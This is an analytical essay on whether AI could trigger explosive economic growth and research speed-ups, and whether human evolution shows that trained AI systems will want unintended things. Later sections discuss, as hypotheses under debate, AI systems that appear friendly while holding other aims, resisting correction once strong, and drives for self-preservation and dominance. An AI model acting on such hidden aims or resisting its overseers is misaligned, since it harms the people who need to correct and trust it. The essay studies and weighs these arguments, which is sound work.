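Hanson's forecast came from a model that is at least definite enough to check. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time the estimates are really of population, because economic historians assume that income per person stayed close to subsistence. Hanson, who revised the paper in 2000, described the whole history as a few exponential curves, each with its own fixed doubling time, and combined them with the formula

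C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the old way of living, y that of the new one, and a sets how abruptly the second takes over. If a is 1, the two simply add up. If a is very large, C equals whichever is bigger, so growth switches at once from the old rate to the new one. The best fit has a sharp switch to farming and a very slow one to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became the larger part | Speed relative to the previous mode |
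|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If a fourth mode were faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate, though a later version, Hanson (2000), says only that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode.

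A small change to the model removes the precision. Hanson also tried adding up four exponential curves, without the formula for slow and fast switches. That version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. This makes two of the past jumps much smaller, so the same reasoning as before gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Across the two versions, the forecasts range from about ten days to four years.

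Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. World output grew 37-fold, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold and Hanson's preferred version predicted 22-fold. Later data allow a second test of the preferred version, which predicts that growth speeds up towards a doubling every six years. In that version, the old and new modes have equal weight in 2020, so the growth rate that year should be the average of their two rates, which means a doubling time of about 12.5 years. Growth was not speeding up in this way. World output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

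Hanson's popular article *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) uses the observed doubling time of about 15 years and says that past transitions sped up growth 60- to 250-fold. It again forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of three weeks to three months, so the published forecast seems to rely on the six-year figure.

The article does give a cause, as Yudkowsky had asked. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an invention that improves one industry can't raise overall growth much, but one that replaces human labour could. Factories can make computers much faster than parents and schools can produce workers. Computing also gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and a growing economy would spend more on improving it. Hanson expected the machines that replace workers to be detailed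 computer copies of human brains, but the argument applies to any machine that does most jobs as well as people.

The causal argument, that growth should speed up if machines can replace labour, does not depend on the two earlier accelerations. The history contributes only the size of the jump, and nothing about farming explains why AI should produce a jump of the same size. That estimate assumes that a statistical relation between three ratios will hold again, and one of those ratios concerns the size of animal brains. The forecast for AI is about the doubling time of world output, which is easy to measure, but it leaves the date open by decades, so slow growth in any given year does not refute it. The causal argument is easier to test, because it would be wrong if machines came to do most paid work and output still doubled only every 15 years.

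### Growth that reaches infinity

Hanson's curves grow at a fixed rate until a new mode takes over. Other researchers think that the growth rate itself has risen with the size of the economy. Roodman writes this as

dy/dt = sy^(1+B)

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is greater than 0, a bigger economy has a higher growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic.

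Take s = 0.02 and B = 1, so that output grows each year by 0.02 times its own square, and start at y = 1. The growth rate is 2% at first. Under exponential growth it would stay there, and output would be 2.7 after 50 years. But here the rate reaches 4% when output reaches 2, and 8% when output reaches 4. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. These times add up to 50 years, however many doublings one includes. Calculus gives the same result, because 1/y falls by exactly 0.02 a year:

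y = 1 / (1 − 0.02t)

At t = 50 the denominator is zero and output is infinite. A smaller B delays this but doesn't prevent it, as long as B is above zero. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings add up to a finite time.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to world output reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10%. Roodman's model is much more careful because it lets random shocks at each moment affect later growth. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median year for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that it never happens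 is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

Roodman does not think output can become infinite, because that would break the laws of physics. The tiny probability assumes that the equation keeps holding, which is in doubt. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth in rich countries suggest, and names AI as the most likely cause of a large increase in output.

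Economists have a mechanism for hyperbolic growth. More people have more ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea. Better ideas raise output, and for most of history extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, which show a similar slowdown. They took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

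AI could close the loop again if firms can spend extra output on machines that produce ideas. This mechanism is a good reason to take faster growth seriously, but it is separate from Roodman's equation, which contains only world output. When the equation is fitted to the whole record, the last fifty years appear as a disturbance. A causal explanation would instead be that the relation stopped holding when extra income no longer produced extra people. The question would then be whether AI research restores it.

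Some recent evidence counts against even exponential growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) study total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They find that it rises by roughly equal amounts, rather than equal percentages, across countries and periods. In Roodman's notation, B would be −1 for productivity. Their data come from economies in which people do the research, so the finding can't show what would happen with the loop.

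### How good are the ancient figures?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support any of these curves. Most population figures from before modern times are guesses. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to world population up to 1700, the exponent was somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. That range is consistent with both steady exponential growth, which corresponds to an exponent of zero, and a fair amount of acceleration.

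Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, whereas any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more simply that growth must have sped up before the Industrial Revolution. If output grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have increased it about 13,000-fold by the year 0, which nobody thinks happened. But Christiano also acknowledged that this argument depends heavily on the figure for the year 0. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase before the year 0, which is quite believable, and the acceleration largely disappears. A single guess about output in Roman times can therefore determine whether the data fit Hanson's separate growth modes or Roodman's single accelerating curve.

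Garfinkel also objects, as Yudkowsky did about computer chips, that a single equation with one exponent treats growth in every era as the same process at different sizes, even though the causes differed. For hunters, human evolution may have driven much of the growth. Farmers grew richer as a group by clearing land, breeding better crops and keeping draught animals. Modern economies rely on fossil fuels, schooling and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together, and that long lists also justify less confidence in any forecast. Christiano reads the history as "maybe, maybe not" on a coming acceleration. That is still useful to someone who assumes that growth will stay near its recent rate. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, similarly argued that 120 years of steady growth are too few to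 rule out another increase. Neither argument estimates when growth would accelerate or how fast it would become.

### When AI does the AI research

One can also model the loop that Yudkowsky had in mind without using world history. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and AI systems do all the research into better AI software. Software efficiency, S, measures how much useful work the chips can do. If S doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or run them twice as fast. But each improvement is harder to find than the last.

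A number called r describes the balance. If the total research done so far, R, doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. In symbols, S is proportional to R^r. To double S once, the company must therefore multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as much research gets done per month. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

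times as long as the last.

With r = 1.2, the factor is 2^(−1/6), or 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. With r = 0.8, it is 2^(1/4), or 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 12 months |
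| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 29 months |
| Time for all ten | 3.1 years | 5 years | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after four years and seven months. But r can't stay at 1.2, because there must be a best possible program for any given task. As researchers approach it, r has to fall below 1, much as the pondweed's growth slows when it runs out of space.

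This equation has the same form as Roodman's, with B = 1 − 1/r. An r of 1.2 corresponds to a B of about 0.17, and Roodman's B of 0.55 would correspond to an r of about 2.2. But 2.2 shouldn't be taken as an estimate for AI, because Roodman's exponent describes farmers and factories rather than programmers, and the two values are unrelated.

People often compare this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits each split causes. With k = 0.8, a thousand splits lead to 800, then 640, until the reaction dies out after about 5,000 in all. With k = 1.2, there are about 6,000 splits in the tenth generation and 9 million in the fiftieth. A small difference in k can determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing, just as a small difference in r can determine whether progress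 slows down or speeds up.

Chain reactions and software progress both have a threshold, but they behave differently on either side of it. Below the threshold, a chain reaction dies out, while software with r = 0.8 keeps doubling, but less and less often. Above it, a chain reaction grows exponentially because each generation of neutrons takes about the same time, whereas software with r = 1.2 doubles faster each time. It is also easier to measure how close a reactor is to the threshold. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor layer by layer and counted neutrons as they went. Below the threshold, the count is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so they could calculate k and predict at which layer the reaction would sustain itself. An AI company would like to know r in the same way before it hands over its research to AI.

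### What is r, and do the chips run out?

To estimate r from the past, a researcher compares how often software efficiency has doubled with how often cumulative research has. If efficiency doubled three times while research doubled 2.5 times, r is 1.2. If research actually doubled 3.75 times, r is 0.8. An error of that size is easy to make because nobody records research input directly, and the evidence is a mixture of staff numbers, salaries and computing budgets. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought put r at about 1.2 for the moment when AI takes over the research, and considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. At 0.4 each doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes 0.6 times as long, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

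A large part of the dispute is about experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas by training networks, and this uses chips. If the number of chips is fixed, faster thinking may just mean longer queues. Hanson's formula for combining old and new modes happens to describe the disagreement well, with x now standing for research labour and y for the computing power available for experiments. Suppose AI makes labour ten times as plentiful and computing power stays the same:

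- If a is close to 0 and both inputs matter equally, research speeds up by the square root of ten, or 3.2 times.
- If a is −1, research speeds up 1.8 times.
- If a is extremely negative, the scarcer input sets the pace, and research doesn't speed up at all.

Even in the first, mildest case, doubling S makes research only √2 times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before, whereas in the simple model it would take 11% less time. People who expect an acceleration reply that more efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. This restores the original threshold for small experiments, but does less for those that are informative only at full scale. So an estimate of r means little unless its author says whether it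 counts thinking alone or both thinking and experiments.

### Measured speed-ups

Evidence from 2026 concerns something different, the speed of progress at a company where people still direct the research. From August to October, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

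METR gave several reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 from METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Much of the acceleration appears in models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimate was 1.7 without the newest of these.

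The biggest difficulty for outsiders in checking METR's report is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of a runaway acceleration who thought the report "is missing too much". That is a fair comment on how far readers can check the report, but it gives no reason to think that METR misread the evidence it saw.

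In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much research labour must have increased for overall progress to double in speed. Capabilities grow through both better software and more training compute. Growth in training compute did not accelerate, so software progress must have sped up more than twofold, perhaps two- to threefold. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settles on roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times as productive.

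The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's figure assumes the mild case, with a close to 0. If a were −1, research could never go more than twice as fast however much labour AI added, and a threefold speed-up in software would be impossible. The METR result could therefore count as evidence against severe bottlenecks, but only if the threefold figure is accurate. The polls can't confirm that figure, since METR regarded them as very weak evidence. METR saw no sign of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment.

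### A forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, they had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a system is one that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

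They reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, and later dates when the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Most of these results use figures from a single company over about a year, so they are not independent. If the November figure is too high, several of the forecasts are too early for the same reason. The same model has also led the group to later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had before, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No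 Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the latest change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

None of this measures r. METR found that AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers, with few fully autonomous contributions. While AI takes over more of the work, research labour rises steeply and progress accelerates even if r is 0.8. The slowdown would appear only later, once little human work was left to hand over and each new idea still took more effort than the last. One would expect to see the pace double early on with either value of r.

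Still, the research loop does much better on the three questions than the growth curves do. It depends on a relation between cumulative research and software efficiency, which people can study in AI itself. A company can measure efficiency by how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed score, and it can count the hours, tokens and chips that go into research, though outsiders mostly can't. The prediction of a runaway would be refuted if AI did nearly all the research, the number of chips stayed the same, and each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last, because the effective r would then be below 1. The world economy could still be slow to use what the laboratories produced, depending on how firms adopt new technology. But the first evidence would come from the laboratories, within a few doublings, and it wouldn't depend on estimates of the world's population in the year 0.

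## Does human evolution show what trained AI systems will want?

A company that lets AI systems run its research will want to know what those systems are trying to achieve. Yudkowsky, who told Hanson that farming and industry were poor guides to self-improving machines, draws on human evolution instead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, both of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use it to argue that developers can't choose what a powerful AI system will want.

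Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet hardly anyone today tries to leave as many as possible. People want sex, sweet food, status and happy children because ancestors who wanted these things had more surviving offspring. These wants persist even where they no longer lead to offspring. People now use contraception, and they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI training. They think a system rewarded for being helpful will come to want things that accompany helpfulness in training, and once it is powerful enough, it will get them in ways that help nobody. They conclude in their book that an AI's eventual preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories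 of doom*).

In Hesse's layout, the argument looks like this:

| | Human evolution (source) | AI training (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | natural selection | gradient descent and reinforcement learning |
| What it favours | leaving descendants | low error, high reward |
| What it changes | genes | parameters |
| Early conditions | life in small bands of hunter-gatherers | training tasks |
| Later conditions | cities, contraception, sweeteners | new powers and inventions |
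| Result | people want things other than descendants | the system wants things its developers did not intend (inferred) |

The important relation is between the entries in the left-hand column. Selection depended on how many descendants people left, whatever their reasons for having them. Before contraception, wanting sex led to children about as reliably as wanting children did. Afterwards the two desires led to different behaviour, and people already had a strong desire for sex. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), a review of the book, paraphrases the core claim in similar terms, saying that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that selection or training produced it.

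(Dan Hendrycks has made a different argument, which Boudry and Friederich examine in *The Selfish Machine?* Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. In the book, natural selection is only the source.)

### Possible, likely or catastrophic

People draw three conclusions of very different strength from this comparison: that a mismatch between training and aims is possible, that it is likely, and that it will be catastrophic.

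One case is enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce something with other goals. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which rejects the argument as a whole, accepts this. The conclusion hardly depends on evolution. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which would get the barn painted. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes the passage to show that the book has an argument about training that doesn't mention evolution. If that is right, someone could reject the comparison with evolution and still worry that a trained AI might want something other than what it was trained to do.

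To show that a mismatch is likely, one needs to know how often such processes produce one. Suppose someone has no idea, and treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally probable. After seeing n cases, all of them mismatches, this person should give the next case a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

of being a mismatch too. With human evolution as the only case, that is 2/3, and there is still a one in four chance that mismatches happen less than half the time. To reach 99%, which is closer to "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned", the person would need 98 mismatches in a row. The calculation also assumes that AI training belongs in the same class as evolution, which is what the critics deny.

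Human evolution gives least support to the catastrophic conclusion, because people's indifference to fitness has not been a catastrophe for their genes. There are about eight billion people, and *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argues that humanity is doing "staggeringly well" by the standard of selection. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, that the match between what people want and what selection favors is poor and will get worse. They point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, birth rates are falling, and most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery. They think most parents would welcome it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes.

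*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that this confuses two meanings of "gene". Selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. If it favoured copies of the molecule itself, cells would be full of spare DNA, which takes few resources to make. A child without DNA who still inherited the parents' traits would therefore count as offspring. This is a good objection to the imaginary treatment, but it doesn't affect the contraception example. Sucralose is a weak example for another reason. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that too much sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so a sweetener without calories may bring them closer to what selection favoured.

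Human evolution therefore shows a partial mismatch between what evolution selected for and what humans want, in a species that is thriving for now. The prediction of catastrophe comes from a separate claim about power and resources. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. That may be true, but human evolution provides no example of it.

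### Two training runs

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison misdescribes what happened to humans. When an AI system behaves well in training and badly afterwards, it is the same system in both settings. But the people who live in modern cities did not grow up as hunter-gatherers on the savannah. People learn throughout their lives from what they perceive and what they find rewarding, so a hunter-gatherer and a city-dweller are the results of two separate training runs. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares this to training a system in one environment and a fresh copy in another, then seeing the two behave differently. A developer would expect such a difference after running the same training program on two different sets of data.

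If Pope is right, the source lacks the relation the argument relies on, because human wants did not form under one set of conditions and then persist under another. How far this is true depends on how much of what people want is inborn. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution has mostly designed a way of learning. He adds that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that school. A craving for ice cream has to be learned, but if a liking for sugar and fat is inborn, that liking did persist from ancestral conditions into modern ones. Pope's point is therefore a critical disanalogy for learned tastes but not for inborn ones.

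The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Pope's description is not reassuring even if it is accurate, because it implies that what a system ends up wanting depends on the details of its data and training conditions. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data and with new methods, so they will keep getting new results. This is a fair reason for worry, but it no longer depends on people's use of contraception.

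### Raising an AI like a child

Pope proposes learning within a lifetime as a better analogy for training than evolution, as do Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize. Learning changes the connections in a brain and gradient descent changes the parameters of a network, so both act directly on what produces behaviour. Selection acts on genes, which contain nothing that a person has learned. Barnett and colleagues compare selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. It would not be surprising if that network had quirks that nobody could predict from the objective used to train the algorithm, but this tells us little about a network that developers train directly.

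They conclude that we usually do get what we train for. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too. S.K., who commented on their essay line by line, replies that many societies have condemned extramarital sex without stopping people from having it. The examples differ in that few people have a strong inborn urge to charge interest, so teaching them that it is wrong meets little resistance.

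Yudkowsky and Soares reject this source too. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that people may have come to feel for one another because our ancestors needed to predict what others in their group would do. Since everyone had a similar brain, each could use their own as a template. On this account, imitating another person's pain in our own brain makes us feel some of it, which is why we wince when we see someone else drop a rock on their toe. An AI does not start out with a brain like ours, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and the same upbringing would affect it differently than it affects a human.

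Children's learning depends heavily on inborn reactions, some of which have no known counterpart in AI systems. But these reactions can also work against parents, who can't stop people from finding it rewarding to bully, cheat or take revenge. Developers, by contrast, can decide what their system is rewarded for. Training an AI system could therefore be harder than raising a child in one respect and easier in another, so childhood doesn't show that training will instil the right aims any more than evolution shows that it won't.

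### Fine control

The genome is also small. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much. Selection can add only a few bits of information to the genome in each generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter after every batch of text.

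Barnett and colleagues think this fine control lets training shape behaviour much more closely and predictably than selection did. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Because the genome is so small, selection had to find simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this, since no genome could hold a complete guide to faking friendship. A network has room for an enormous number of separate patterns about what to say in which situation, so it can seem friendly without anything like friendship behind it.

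Both arguments are plausible, but the difference in size does not fully support either. Suppose one network aims at red barns and another at bright colours, but both give the same output for every training example. Their error is then the same, so it does not favour red barns, however finely gradient descent can adjust the parameters. Fine control therefore does not remove the relation that produced the human result. It does let developers correct a fault faster once they see it, because they can train against an unwanted behaviour directly, while selection depended on a suitable mutation arising.

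How often the process checks behaviour matters more than how finely it can adjust the parameters. Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist says that natural selection depends only on which genes spread, so it is compatible with many different sets of wants. Training on text corrects the network at every word, which leaves far fewer possibilities open. The pessimist replies that developers then put the same network through reinforcement learning, where a coding system may write a thousand lines and get a single score for all of them, which is much more like counting offspring. So evolution differs critically from the part of training in which a network learns to predict text, but hardly at all from the part in which it learns to get things done.

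Yudkowsky and Soares also weaken their own analogy by stressing how much evolution differs from AI training. They think evolution would almost certainly produce different results if it ran again from the level of a jellyfish, and they warn readers to use biological analogies with care. If the human outcome was that accidental, it supports the claim that outcomes are hard to predict, but it is poor evidence about which outcome AI training will have.

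### A designer who can look ahead

Evolution had no foresight. Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that selection could not act against people who would have liked ice cream too much, because there was none on the savannah. AI developers can anticipate a temptation, put it into the training data and penalise a system that gives in. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed this among five differences between evolution and AI training, and Harms replied to all five.

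Harms agrees that foresight is an important difference between developers and evolution, and that it gives some hope, but doubts that developers can look far enough ahead. For example, a future technology might copy human minds onto computers, and one of these copies might alter itself until it wanted only to do accounting. Hardly anything in a language model's training concerns how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives involved condoms.

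Bentham's Bulldog also asked what in an AI corresponds to liking sex. Harms lists habits that go with good behaviour in training but would be bad as ultimate aims, such as being polite, ending answers with a question, refusing to reproduce song lyrics and telling people what they want to hear. The list shows that current systems have tendencies of this kind, but not that a system would pursue any of them at the expense of everything else, which the argument requires.

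Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most serious of the five differences is that selection favoured fitness but never a belief that fitness matters. Harms replies that reinforcement learning is the same, because the reward depends on what the system does, not on what it believes. This seems right, and it is one of the closest matches between evolution and AI training. Bentham's Bulldog explained to Harms that the point was really about the people training AI, who examine the system and try to find out whether it has the right aims. Harms accepts that this difference is real, since an intelligent designer can check, anticipate and adapt.

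This difference matters because nobody examined our ancestors' wants before conditions changed or adjusted them afterwards. A mismatch is still possible, since designers make mistakes, but we can't infer its likelihood from the human case. How much the difference helps depends on whether developers can detect an unwanted aim while they can still correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance to correct it ends when a system becomes strong enough to resist, so methods that developers could test only on weaker systems must work the first time on the stronger one. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period with systems that people can't simply switch off but that can't take over the world either. They compare such systems to Microsoft. This dispute is about how fast AI improves, which human evolution can't settle.

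### Chimpanzees, golden retrievers and hens

Matthew Barnett had earlier criticized how people choose analogies for AI. Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming when young and then tear off its owner's face when it grows up. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Barnett accepts the chimpanzee as a way to show that an AI could turn out badly despite a good upbringing, but not as a better prediction than the retriever of what will probably happen. In Barnett's view, people seem to choose between the two based on the conclusion they want, and the same bias leads them to choose evolution over childhood learning as an analogy.

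Defenders replied that everyone uses some analogies and rejects others, and that comparing several helps guard against bias. But comparing them helps only if there is a reason to prefer one. Both pets are poor sources by Bartha's test, because the owner's training plays only a small part in how dangerous or gentle the animal is. A chimpanzee is dangerous because of its wild ancestry, and a retriever is gentle because breeders selected gentle dogs for many generations.

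The process of breeding retrievers is a better source for an analogy with AI training than the retriever itself. A breeder, unlike nature, chooses which behaviour to favour and in what surroundings.

| Source | Who decides what is favoured | What changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | nobody | genes | people use contraception |
| Selective breeding | the breeder | genes | mostly friendly dogs, some vicious hens |
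| Childhood learning | inborn rewards, and partly adults | connections in the brain | most people adopt local customs, with exceptions |
| AI training (the target) | the developer | parameters | unknown |

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, the dogs would remain roughly loyal as they became smarter than us. The pessimist answers with experiments that went wrong. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist thinks a breeder who thought carefully about what the selection rewarded could have expected this.

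The hens are a closer match to the barn than human beings are. The breeder chose the criterion, and the birds met it in a way the breeder did not want. Their surroundings did not have to change. Breeding also has an advantage over human evolution because people have done it thousands of times. Counting how often breeders got the behaviour they selected for, and how often they got something like the hens, would give evidence of how likely such failures are, not only that they are possible. Neither side of the debate has offered such a count. It would still leave out the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, because no breeder has produced an animal cleverer than the breeder.

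Another way to choose a source is by its record. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one side lists facts about neural networks that evolution would have suggested. Networks can fit their training data too closely and do badly elsewhere, as species can adapt to one habitat and die in another. Networks that learn a new task often lose an old skill, as species lose organs they no longer use. The other side objects that people noticed these matches only afterwards, whereas the brain has helped engineers design networks, such as those that recognise images. On that record, brains are the better source, though both sides agree that detailed knowledge of networks is better than either analogy.

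*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the same point with wars. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is useful for guessing about the next war but useless for one already under way, because even rough reports from the front are better evidence. People can now examine trained systems directly, and Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore this evidence when it is favourable. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence of its aims, since training made it talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could suspect a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits on the same grounds. But nobody has trained the colleague on millions of examples of how to appear generous. After such training, a system's friendly talk is weak evidence of its aims, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations is better evidence.

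### The human leap in ability

Yudkowsky and Soares's circle also uses human evolution to make a separate argument about abilities. Human brains grew over millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. An AI system might make a similar leap during training, and methods of control that worked before the leap might fail after it. Soares called this the *sharp left turn*.

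Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Other animals pass on their genes, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each person then makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of genetic evolution. If only one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches the next generation, culture still takes more than 100,000 steps for each genetic step. This assumes that a brain update is worth as much as a step of evolution, and Pope thinks it is probably worth more.

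On this account, a huge amount of learning went to waste until culture made use of it. Pope thinks AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what it produces, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. He compares anyone who still fears a leap to a car maker who worries about explosions because cars from a fictional firm called EVO-Inc. kept exploding. EVO-Inc. used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers know that this caused the explosions and don't do it, so they can learn nothing about their own cars from EVO-Inc.'s.

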